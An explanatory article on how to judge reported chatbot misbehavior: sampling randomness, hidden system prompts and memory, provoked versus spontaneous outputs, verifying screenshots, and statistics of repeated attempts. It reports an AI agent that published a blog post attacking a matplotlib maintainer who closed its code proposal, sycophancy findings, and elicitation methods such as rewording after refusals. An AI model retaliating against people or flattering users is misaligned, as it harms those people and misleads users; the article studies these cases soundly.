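# Provoked and spontaneous chatbot misbehavior: judging what a reported incident shows

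## Why the same chatbot gives different answers to different users

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text. Well-known chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict the next word. Their developers also train them to be polite and to refuse dangerous requests. This usually works, and when it fails, people often publish the result. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) lists threats of blackmail and declarations of love among the replies that users reported in February 2023, after Microsoft built a chatbot into its search engine Bing.

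A reported bad reply may have been provoked by a user who spent hours trying to get it, or it may have been a spontaneous response to an ordinary question. Anyone deciding whether a chatbot is dangerous, or whether its maker is to blame, needs to know which it was, and a picture of the reply usually doesn't show this. Two people can type the same words into the same chatbot and get different answers, partly by chance and partly because the model receives other text along with the message, much of it hidden from the user.

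### A random draw

A language model takes the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word, or punctuation mark). To write a reply, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats until the reply is complete.

Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot, in the same words, whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products, and the model gives "No" a 99.9% probability as the first word and "Yes" 0.1%. On average, 999 of them will read a correct warning and one will get "Yes" without having done anything different. Once "Yes" is in the context, the model will most likely go on to explain why the mixture is safe.

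Most chatbots have a button that generates another answer to the same message, which lets users see that each answer is drawn from several possible ones. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it never chose one. Shanahan and colleagues make an exception for systems that write the object down in hidden notes, as current models that reason before answering can do.

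Even when developers turn off a model's randomness by having it always pick the most likely token, identical questions can still get different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process many users' requests in batches. Batch size varies with traffic and affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because of rounding, a different order gives slightly different sums. Other people's use of the service can therefore affect the answer.

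A model whose most likely answer to a question is harmless may still give a harmful one if asked many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small, openly available models with safety training. The questions were blunt, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and used none of the usual tricks for getting around a refusal. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. Over 10,000 random draws per question, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

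Those numbers may be too high, because another model graded the answers, and over 10,000 draws even a tiny rate of false alarms would make many questions look bad at least once. The tests also used small models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how often today's leading chatbots fail. But one clean answer is weak evidence of safety, and that conclusion doesn't depend on extreme repetition. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single try misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

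### The rest of the context

The message a user types is often a small part of the context. The system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to the model, comes before it. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reprints 30-odd such instructions that Bing's chatbot received and its users did not see. They include a rule against disclosing the chatbot's internal name, Sydney, and a demand for "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging" replies.

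Some companies have since become more open, up to a point. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of Claude's core instructions, which applies to some chats with web search turned off; other chats use versions that it keeps to itself. Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text. Claude's answer described extra blocks of instructions for memory, web search and other tools, which depend on what the user has enabled. (A model's account of its own instructions is shaky evidence, though this one fits what Anthropic admits.)

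ChatGPT users can write their own custom instructions, which apply to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* confirms that people who open a link to a shared conversation don't see these instructions. Someone could write "insult me in every reply" in theirs, politely ask for a soup recipe, and publish a genuine conversation in which ChatGPT appears to insult them unprovoked.

Memory is harder to keep track of because the user may not know what is in it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved details, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of memory, depending on the plan and the region. ChatGPT may show the account holder which of these contributed to a reply, but the list can be incomplete, and OpenAI leaves it out of shared links.

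Earlier turns in the conversation also affect the answer, and a screenshot shows only as much of them as the person taking it chooses. A shared link is better evidence, but OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a user can share a single response without the rest of the conversation. A chatbot with web search also adds retrieved pages to the context. A reader may see a citation to such a page, but not the passage used in the answer. Memory can change the search terms, so two users who ask the same question may get different pages.

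A screenshot shows the last message, the reply and perhaps a few earlier turns. It leaves out the system prompt, the custom instructions, the memory and the text of retrieved pages, and often the identity of the model. Willison (2025) reposted a statement by Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, that ChatGPT may switch to another model for sensitive or emotional topics, one message at a time. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Anthropic similarly sends some of a narrow set of risky requests to a less capable model.

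The hidden text can substantially change at least one kind of bad behavior, excessive agreement with the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending about 90 messages each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from each student's chats in the context, and checked whether the replies found any fault with the person asking. Adding a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from the chats, raised over-agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. The sample is small, and flattery is very different from threats or slurs. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) addresses behavior closer to those, and reports that truthful, harmless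 personal details in memory can also distort a chatbot's safety behavior.

### Four ways to get the same screenshot

Imagine a screenshot in which a chatbot advises someone with high blood pressure to stop taking their pills. Here are four invented histories for it:

- Fabricated: someone edits the words on the page in a web browser and takes a picture. No chatbot ever produced the reply.
- Provoked: a user asks the chatbot to play a quack doctor who despises medicine. It refuses twice. The user rewords the request until the quack gives the advice, then crops the picture to the last reply.
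- Led: a user writes that the pills cause dizziness, that a sister quit and feels wonderful, that doctors overprescribe anyway, and wouldn't it be sensible to stop? The chatbot agrees. The user wanted reassurance and had no thought of making it misbehave.
- Spontaneous: a user asks whether grapefruit juice goes with the tablets, and the reply is to stop taking them.

All four pictures could be identical after cropping. Calling a behavior "provoked" describes how someone obtained it and doesn't settle how serious it is. Trolls, journalists and professional safety testers all practice elicitation, which means deliberately trying to bring out a behavior, and what they find may be trivial or very serious.

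A chatbot either wrote the words in a reported exchange or it didn't, though a picture can mix real and altered text. The boundaries between provoked, led and spontaneous misbehavior are less clear. As a conversation grows, it outweighs the short description of the chatbot's character in the system prompt, and Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user can steer the chatbot into a new role this way "deliberately or unwittingly". In McGregor's reading of a famous case, a *New York Times* columnist's messages to Bing were "innocent enough" but kept nudging the conversation toward darker material. Another reader might call the same messages a provocation, and the difference can depend on intentions that a transcript doesn't show.

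Chance can also blur the line between provoked and spontaneous misbehavior. Suppose the user with the grapefruit question mischievously presses the regenerate button 400 times and publishes the worst reply. No single message steered the chatbot, and an ordinary user could have received the same reply on the first try, but the person who published it was clearly trying to get a bad one. It seems right to call this provoked, as long as everyone remembers that the provocation lay entirely in the number of tries.

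### Two opposite mistakes

In principle, how often ordinary users get a bad reply depends on the share of conversations in which each context comes up and the chance of a bad reply in that context. Multiplying these two numbers for each possible context and adding up the products gives the overall rate. A provoked output is evidence of the chance of a bad reply in one unusual context, but it is almost no evidence of how often anyone else ends up in that context.

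One mistake is to treat output forced by an unusual context as typical. The blood-pressure quack is an obvious case, but the forcing can be much lighter. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, describes a popular "screenshot attack" in which the user makes a chatbot answer a controversial question with only yes or no. The one-word answer is real, but it is a poor guide to what the chatbot writes when it has room to explain. Anthropic has since added a line to Claude's system prompt that allows it to decline to give the short answer.

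Concluding that the trick has exposed the chatbot's true self takes the same mistake further. Shanahan and colleagues agree that a model that learned from all kinds of human writing can produce nasty characters, and that a successful trick proves it. But they deny that the nasty character is real and the polite one a mask, calling it "role-play all the way down". Their argument is about the raw model, before a company trains it into a particular character, so it fits finished products less neatly. It still shows that we can't infer what a chatbot is really like just from what someone got it to write.

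The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real fault because someone had to force it out, often without checking whether ordinary users could trigger it too. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of their harmful questions in 25 ways each, with no attempt at trickery. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully. When asked how xenophobic beliefs "can be most potently spread", it had a 19% chance. This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, so the example is deliberately extreme. Still, a person might type either question. A tester who tried dozens of phrasings to find the second question looks like someone gaming the system, but somebody else will use that phrasing without searching for it.

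The scale of a service is another reason not to dismiss a reported incident. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance will turn up about once a day, on average, in a service that handles a million such requests a day. However, Angell and colleagues note that a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing flattery or invented facts in the models they tested, so it would be wrong to assume that every fault affects every kind of user.

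Critics, and people who want attention, have a motive to make the first mistake, and companies have a motive to make the second. Judging a report without falling into either means working through some questions in order, since an early answer can make the later ones pointless:

1. Did it happen? If the exchange is a fake, there is nothing further to explain about the chatbot.
2. How did the user obtain it? This covers the whole context, including the parts out of view, and the number of tries.
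3. How often does it happen otherwise? This is a question of prevalence, the share of conversations, messages or users in which the behavior occurs, and the three can give very different figures for the same fault.
4. Who answers for it? The candidates are the developer that built the model, the deployer that put it before the public (often the same company) and the user who pushed.
5. What does it show about the risk of keeping the chatbot in public use? A forced output that no ordinary user would ever meet can still matter here, if the people willing to force it could do harm with what they get.

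## Checking that the reported exchange took place

Faking a chatbot's reply takes about a minute. The developer tools built into most web browsers let anyone retype the words in the browser's own copy of a page. A screenshot of the altered page has the right logo, font and layout, and checking it for image editing won't help because the text was changed before the screenshot was taken. AI can also generate the whole screenshot. Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News* describes a test by the German newsroom CORRECTIV in which ChatGPT, asked for false news reports, produced a convincing screenshot of an article open in a browser.

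A screenshot alone is weak evidence that an exchange took place. A reader can also find the first post, look for a shared link, try the same prompt, ask the company, and look for independent copies. All of these checks can mislead, as they could when Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024 and real and fake answers spread side by side.

### Glue, rocks and a bridge

AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes above Google's search results, using pages the search finds. Google launched them in the United States on May 14, 2024, and within about a week people were posting the worst ones. The New York Times' *Google’s A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) described advice to mix nontoxic glue into pizza sauce so the cheese wouldn't slide off, and to eat at least one rock a day. Google did give both answers. The glue advice seems to have come from an 11-year-old joke on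 Reddit, and the rock advice from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

Another screenshot appeared to show Google recommending a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. The Times first reported this as a Google result too, then corrected its article on May 24 after a Google spokeswoman told the paper that the result was fake and had never appeared. Four days later, The New Daily (2024) still listed the jump among Google's answers. Quartz presented it as real in the same article that reported Google's denial. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024) preserves an X (formerly Twitter) user's warning about a doctored Google answer on depression, written as late as September 19.

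Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote on the company's blog on May 30 that there had been some "odd and erroneous overviews", but that people had also shared "a very large number of faked screenshots". Some fakes were obviously silly. Others suggested that Google had given dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, but Reid wrote that those overviews "never appeared". She encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves.

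Reid also admitted real errors. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Almost nobody had written seriously about the question either, so the overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The advice about glue came from "sarcastic or troll-y content" in discussion forums. In a small number of cases, the system had misread the language on a page.

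Reid added that Google had seen "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". That remark describes how some users got their answers and gives no reason to doubt that they got them. She wrote that Google had made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsense questions, less satire, less use of forum posts where they might mislead, and tighter rules on health. She also reported that overviews broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries where an overview appeared. Those policies cover harmful and obscene material, so the figure does not measure how often overviews were wrong.

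### Finding the first post

Tracing a screenshot to its first appearance provides a date, the exact wording, and a person to ask, all of which the other checks need, but it doesn't show whether the reply is real. Know Your Meme traces a picture of a Google answer that it is safe to leave a dog in a hot car to a May 23 post by the X user @napalmtrees, which drew over 51,000 likes in a day. Neowin reported the answer as genuine. The answer cited a Beatles song that doesn't exist, but an absurd source doesn't prove that a screenshot is fake, since Google's real answer about eating rocks came from The Onion.

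The account that first posted an exchange can reveal more than a screenshot of it. In June 2024 a post on X appeared to come from a Russian troll who had run out of credit for OpenAI's GPT-4o model, because it showed an error message instead of a pro-Trump comment. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) traces it to an account, probably American, that had been picking fights about subjects from motorcycles to whether the world is flat. One screenshot of the original showed five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, so nearly everyone saw the story without seeing the account it came from.

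This check fails when the first post is gone. X suspended the account in the troll case, and people delete posts that attract too much attention. The oldest surviving copy may then look like the first post.

News coverage is no substitute for the original either. Ars Technica had to retract its article on the matplotlib case, described below, because it included quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to the victim.

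### Looking for a shared link

A link to a conversation on the company's own site rules out text altered in the browser, because the words come from the company's server. OpenAI advises checking that a ChatGPT link is on chatgpt.com.

A genuine link to a shared chat proves that the model produced the words, but the user may have dictated them in custom instructions, which people who open the link can't see.

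A shared link from a personal account shows the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link, and it stops working if the user deletes the conversation or the account. A dead link is no sign of a hoax, since the owner may have wanted privacy, but anyone relying on a live link should save a copy. Links from company and school accounts open only for members of the same organization, so outsiders can't check them. In 2024, people who posted AI Overviews couldn't link to the answer they had seen, because a link to a Google search just runs the search again.

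### Trying the same prompt

Reid's suggestion to run the search and see works well when the same answer appears again. Casey Newton confirmed in *Google’s AI search setback*, an article in his newsletter Platformer, that AI Overviews were telling people to eat one to three rocks a day, so readers no longer had to rely on a stranger's screenshot.

A reported answer may fail to reappear because it was faked, but also because of chance or because the company has since fixed the fault. If a chatbot gives a certain bad reply once in a thousand tries, someone who tries 20 times has a 98% chance of not seeing it. Newton added that the answer about eating rocks had gone by the time he published. heise online's *Too much glue on the pizza and gasoline in the spaghetti*, citing The Verge, reported that Google was apparently deleting the embarrassing results by hand. Boston 25 News noted that some overviews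 vanished within hours of the original search.

Google had already changed the system by the time Reid invited the public to check. A day later, New York Times reporters tried the six sample searches Google had used to launch the feature, and only one still produced an overview (*Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws*, 2024). They noted that results can vary by user and location. Anyone who searched for help with depression on May 30 and saw no mention of a bridge learned almost nothing about what Google displayed on May 22, because I'd expect that result whether the reported answer was fake or Google had since fixed a real fault.

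A successful retry can mislead too, since publicity changes the web pages the system reads. In June The Verge asked how much glue to put on pizza and got the bad advice again, this time with a citation to a Business Insider article about the original error. Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, described this as a feedback loop in which coverage of the error helps to reproduce it. She and her colleagues at Fortune got no overview when they tried similar searches, and neither did 9to5Google one day after The Verge's test.

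### Asking the company

The company is usually the only party with records of what its system produced, and its admission of a fault is strong evidence because admitting one is against its interests. Reid's post confirms that the rock and glue answers were real.

Denials need more care. Google's spokeswoman told the Times that some examples were "doctored or that we couldn't reproduce", but those are very different claims. Reid was firmer about the dangerous answers, but she published no logs and didn't explain how Google knew they had never appeared. She is probably right about the bridge, since a company with search records can look up a query, and a false denial would have been a foolish risk when any user might have had proof. Still, the case rests on Google's word. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* rightly points out that only a thorough neutral investigation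 could prove or disprove Google's claims. It also overstates one of them, changing Reid's "very large number" of fakes to "most" of the screenshots.

OpenAI's denial in the troll case is better, because outsiders can check part of it. The supposed error message was presented as JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs, but the code was invalid and the model's name was wrong. OpenAI also conceded that the same person had used its models to write earlier posts on the account, which it could have kept quiet.

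### Looking for independent copies

If several people separately get the same fault, that is good evidence the fault is real, even if it has since been fixed and can't be reproduced. The Daily Dot's *Google’s new AI search tool keeps claiming dogs play professional sports* collected examples from different users. One asked whether a dog had ever played in the NBA and got a yes. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, asked about the NHL and got a yes that named a Calgary Flames center as the dog. A writer for GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* got the same error about the NFL. A shared hoax is unlikely because they asked different questions and two of them are journalists who would be risking their reputations.

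Reposts don't count as separate evidence. The bridge answer turned up in many places, but if they all lead back to one image, there is only one source. Similar pictures from different people aren't always independent either, because people imitate popular jokes. The Times also noticed social media users trying to outdo one another with outlandish results, sometimes doctoring them. A lack of similar reports is weak evidence of a fake, because a rare reply may reach only one person.

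### When the text is real but its author is in doubt

These checks rely on the assumption that if the words are real, the machine wrote them. That assumption was wrong in two cases from early 2026. Both involved AI agents, programs in which a language model acts for long stretches without a person approving each step.

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, screenshots were circulating of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a crab-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and declaring humanity obsolete. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist on the site. Many other posts did appear on the site, but that was weak evidence that an agent had written them, because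 a security hole let people post as any agent. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which accounts people were steering. Agents built with OpenClaw, the software most closely tied to Moltbook, wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. Someone prompting an agent by hand would disrupt that rhythm. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li treated a ratio below 0.5, which means regular posting, as a sign of an agent acting by itself, and a ratio above 1.0, which means erratic posting, as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1.0.

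Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes. None was clearly autonomous:

- Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion began with erratic accounts.
- The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the middle range, but such posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown forced operators to log their agents in again. Li took this as a sign that people had been keeping them going.
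- Affectionate talk of "my human" echoed the site's own suggested topics.
- Li couldn't classify the claims about a secret language.

That figure is the closest available answer to how much of the viral material people wrote or directed, but it counts themes, not posts. Li had no posts of known authorship to test the method on, and 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify. The main evidence for the method is that accounts that posted erratically came back first after the shutdown. That evidence is shaky, because elsewhere in the paper Li says the scheduled agents resumed before their operators did.

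Erratic timing can also come from a machine. *Form Without Function* (2026) examines the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of its data. Of these, 99 acted at irregular intervals, yet their typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and often under one, which the paper treats as a clear sign of automation. Its measure includes comments, which Li left out, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Automation also doesn't rule out human involvement, since a person may have written the script and chosen the message. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) acknowledges that some posts may come from humans imitating agents, and treats its results as patterns on the site rather than clean evidence about independent agents.

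The second case involves a single agent and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. Willison recounts that in February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because it was evidently AI-generated, and the account responded with a link to a blog post attacking him.

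Nobody disputed that the post attacking Shambaugh existed, and he investigated who was behind it in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The account's public record showed 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack published eight hours in. That is good evidence that a machine was running the account, but Shambaugh acknowledges that it doesn't show whether somebody had told the machine to hit back.

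The operator then came forward anonymously, calling the project a "social experiment" in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. By this account, the operator told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work, and otherwise sent it short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (The published statement actually includes the words "I did tell it what to say", almost certainly a slip for "did not", given the sentences around it.)

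The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and not to be an asshole. It contained no call to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. It also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. If all this is true, the attack resembles a led output, one that somebody's instructions drew out unintentionally.

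Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat. These are the estimates of one man, who was the target, but he lists evidence against his favored answer. The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward, and could have invented the file. Shambaugh also cites Li's study as showing that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity, but Li's figure is the share of classifiable accounts with erratic timing, which is weaker evidence.

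Better evidence may never become available. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator has deleted the virtual machine and the server the agent ran on. The agent had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company can supply a full record of what it was told.

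## Finding out how many attempts lie behind a reported output

A person who gets forty dull replies and one appalling one from a chatbot will usually post only the appalling one. Statisticians call this selection, and it can make a rare fault look common even when the screenshot is genuine. To judge such a post, a reader needs to know how many attempts the person made.

Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer to a certain question with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 39% after 500 attempts, 63% after 1,000, and 95% after 3,000. Making 3,000 attempts by hand would be tedious, but a short script can do it in an afternoon.

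Real attempts often aren't independent. Regenerating a response comes close, because the context stays the same each time. But someone who rewords a request after every refusal learns what works, so the chance of a bad answer tends to rise. The formula then needs a separate probability for each attempt, and the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 minus the product of each attempt's chance of going well.

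### Many people trying once

If 500 people each ask the question once, or 100 people each ask it five times, the chance of at least one bad answer is also 39%. Only the lone user who made 500 attempts was trying to get one. If one of the 500 people gets an awful answer and posts it, the other 499 have no reason to post anything.

Someone who posts a strange reply may truthfully say "I only asked once," but this is weak evidence of how common the fault is, since the post reached its readers because it was remarkable. The evidence is stronger if a second person hears about the reply, asks the same question once and gets it too. If the fault appeared in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, that would be quite a coincidence, unless thousands of others also tried and kept quiet when nothing happened, which is quite likely after a post goes viral.

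Users also ask different questions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the version of the formula that gives each query its own probability to all the queries a model receives in public use. If 1,000 users each ask a different question, and ten of those questions carry a 5% chance of a bad answer while the other 990 are perfectly safe, the chance that somebody gets a bad answer is about 40%. If the company had tried 100 of the 1,000 questions at random before launch, it would have had about a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, warn that a model can look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

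### What a run of good answers rules out

A company that couldn't reproduce a reported answer, or a reader who tried the prompt and got something harmless, has the reverse problem of interpreting zero failures. Statisticians use the rule of three for this. If n attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 attempts without a failure, for example, the rate could still be about 1%.

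The rule comes from the same formula. We solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 to find the rate p at which n clean attempts would have a 5% chance of occurring. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation is too rough for fewer than about 30 attempts, and the table uses the exact solution throughout.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one bad answer if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Highest rate still plausible if no answer was bad |
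|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 20 | 2% | 14% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 26% | 1% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

Someone who tries a reported prompt 20 times without reproducing the fault can rule out a fault rate of one in five, but not one in ten.

Drug regulators apply the rule to side effects that nobody had during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and cautions that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. That limit also depends on how hard people looked, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no harm seen" claim to ask how thoroughly researchers checked for harm.

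*Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions*, a 2026 paper, reports no refusals in 100 answers, 20 from each of five chatbots. The overall refusal rate could still be as high as 3%, and the rate for any one chatbot could be as high as 14% because each gave only 20 answers. These limits apply only to questions like the 20 that the researchers wrote from clinical guidelines, and panicked patients may phrase theirs differently.

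The number of attempts matters more for some requests than for others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models and collected 20 answers per prompt from each, varying the random draw and the amount of randomness. The verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) differed among the 20 answers for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. One request for copyrighted text got two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full ones, so three people could have posted genuine screenshots that contradicted each other. Verdicts were most consistent for the 15 prompts about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and another model graded the answers, so the comparison between topics is tentative.

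Larsen found that ten answers were usually enough to learn how one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, responded to a prompt most of the time. But a model that fails 26% of the time could still give ten clean answers, so a check that establishes a chatbot's usual behavior gives very little information about its occasional behavior. Similarly, Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found that four models looked alike after three or fewer tries per prompt but failed at quite different rates when he repeated each prompt 20 to 100 times.

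### What a report should disclose

Someone who publishes a bad reply can make it much easier to judge by including the following:

- Exact prompts: a paraphrase such as "we asked about immigration" can hide the words that made the difference.
- The full transcript, with the refusals left in: a cropped exchange may hide twenty messages of coaxing.
- The number of attempts: this is the n in the formula, and it should count regenerations, rewordings and new chats.
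- Attempts that gave nothing: a reporter who tries ten topics on five chatbots and writes up the one combination that failed has made 50 attempts, even if that one failed on the first try.
- Product or programming interface: developers use the programming interface (API) to connect their own software to a model. It usually comes without the consumer app's system prompt, and a script can send it hundreds of prompts. Two products from one company can differ too. The British consumer group Which? found sometimes striking differences between Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini chatbot, with Overviews better on health and law and Gemini better on money and travel.
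- Model version: *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out that the same chatbot name may stand for different models over time. Someone who sees only a name in the app can at least report that.
- Date: the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report on chatbots from a British fact-checking charity, gives the reason in six words.
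- Custom instructions and memory: both shape the answer out of the reader's sight, so it is best to turn them off or use a new account, and otherwise to say that they were on.

In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot answers, web pages and Reddit threads on 2,797 questions from a decade of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. They published their prompts and code, and switched off Google's personalized search to reduce the influence of earlier searches on the results. They looked for advice that could put a victim in danger, such as a tip to change a password when that would alert the abuser. In the samples they checked by hand, 19.6% of chatbot answers contained damaging advice, compared with 17.3% of web pages and 13.3% of Reddit threads. A screenshot of the worst chatbot answer, though genuine, would not have shown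 that web pages contained damaging advice nearly as often.

### A standard from medicine, and none from journalism

The closest thing to a formal rule on disclosure is the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), which applies to studies of chatbots that give health advice. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. They first reviewed 137 such studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic facts such as the date, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. Then 531 clinicians, researchers, editors and patients voted on what a report should contain, and a panel of 48 settled the final list of 12 items with 39 subitems. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of reporting guidelines, lists six medical journals that published CHART simultaneously.

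Under CHART, researchers give the following details about their questions and answers:

- the name and version of the model and the chatbot, with the date of release or last update
- the prompts, where they came from, and how the researchers developed them
- the route of access, such as the website or the API
- the day, month, year, city and country of the queries
- whether each prompt went into a separate chat
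- every answer the chatbot gave

A flow diagram also has boxes for the number of follow-up prompts, repeat queries, and missing or invalid answers. The guideline's longer companion, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), covers a situation similar to a journalist's failed attempts. Chatbots sometimes refuse a medical question or list options without choosing one, and researchers may rework the prompt until they get a usable answer. The companion therefore encourages researchers to report the number and kind of test prompts they tried.

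CHART has no item for custom instructions or memory, which would be a serious gap if anyone applied it to screenshots from personal accounts. It also governs only what researchers report, so a study can comply without asking any question twice, as long as the researchers disclose this. One completed form, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, records 450 chat sessions in Franklin, Tennessee, between June 12 and 18, 2025, with three prompts, two follow-ups, no missing answers and no repeat queries. This honest disclosure lets readers see that the study can't show how much the answers vary.

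The 2026 study *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* found unsafe or potentially misleading content in answers from all five chatbots it tested. It warned, however, that answers collected over five days don't show whether the chatbots would perform the same way again.

Journalism has no counterpart to CHART. The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that journalism organizations have issued no consistent ethical standards for covering generative AI, though the Society of Professional Journalists is revising its code of ethics for the first time since 2014. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) covers a newsroom's own use of AI, such as whether its journalists verify chatbot output. Public databases of AI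 incidents rely heavily on news articles, so if an article leaves out the number of attempts, the database entry probably will too.

Some newsrooms disclose a good deal anyway. In 2025 Reuters and a researcher tested nine phishing emails written with five chatbots on 108 older volunteers. The article, which Carrier Management (2025) reprinted, reports that about 11% of the volunteers clicked, that four of the nine emails drew no clicks, and that the results don't measure which chatbot is better at deceiving people. NPR went further and made a mostly reassuring result its main finding. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test that NPR ran with the ratings company NewsGuard. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.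 A less scrupulous reporter could have written an alarming article from the few failures in the same test.

### The case against full disclosure

People who talk to chatbots for hours often mention their health, their marriage or their friends, and publishing a full transcript would expose all of it. Reporters also have sources to protect. *Breaking News* (2024), a study of journalists' use of chatbots based on a public collection of chat logs, found that some of the material they had pasted in may have come from private conversations. The usual solution is to cut the private passages, mark the length of each cut, and let an editor or outside expert read the full transcript. This works well when the private matter is incidental, but when a user's account of a breakdown prompted the chatbot's harmful reply, cutting it also removes the explanation for the reply, and readers have to trust whoever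 read the original.

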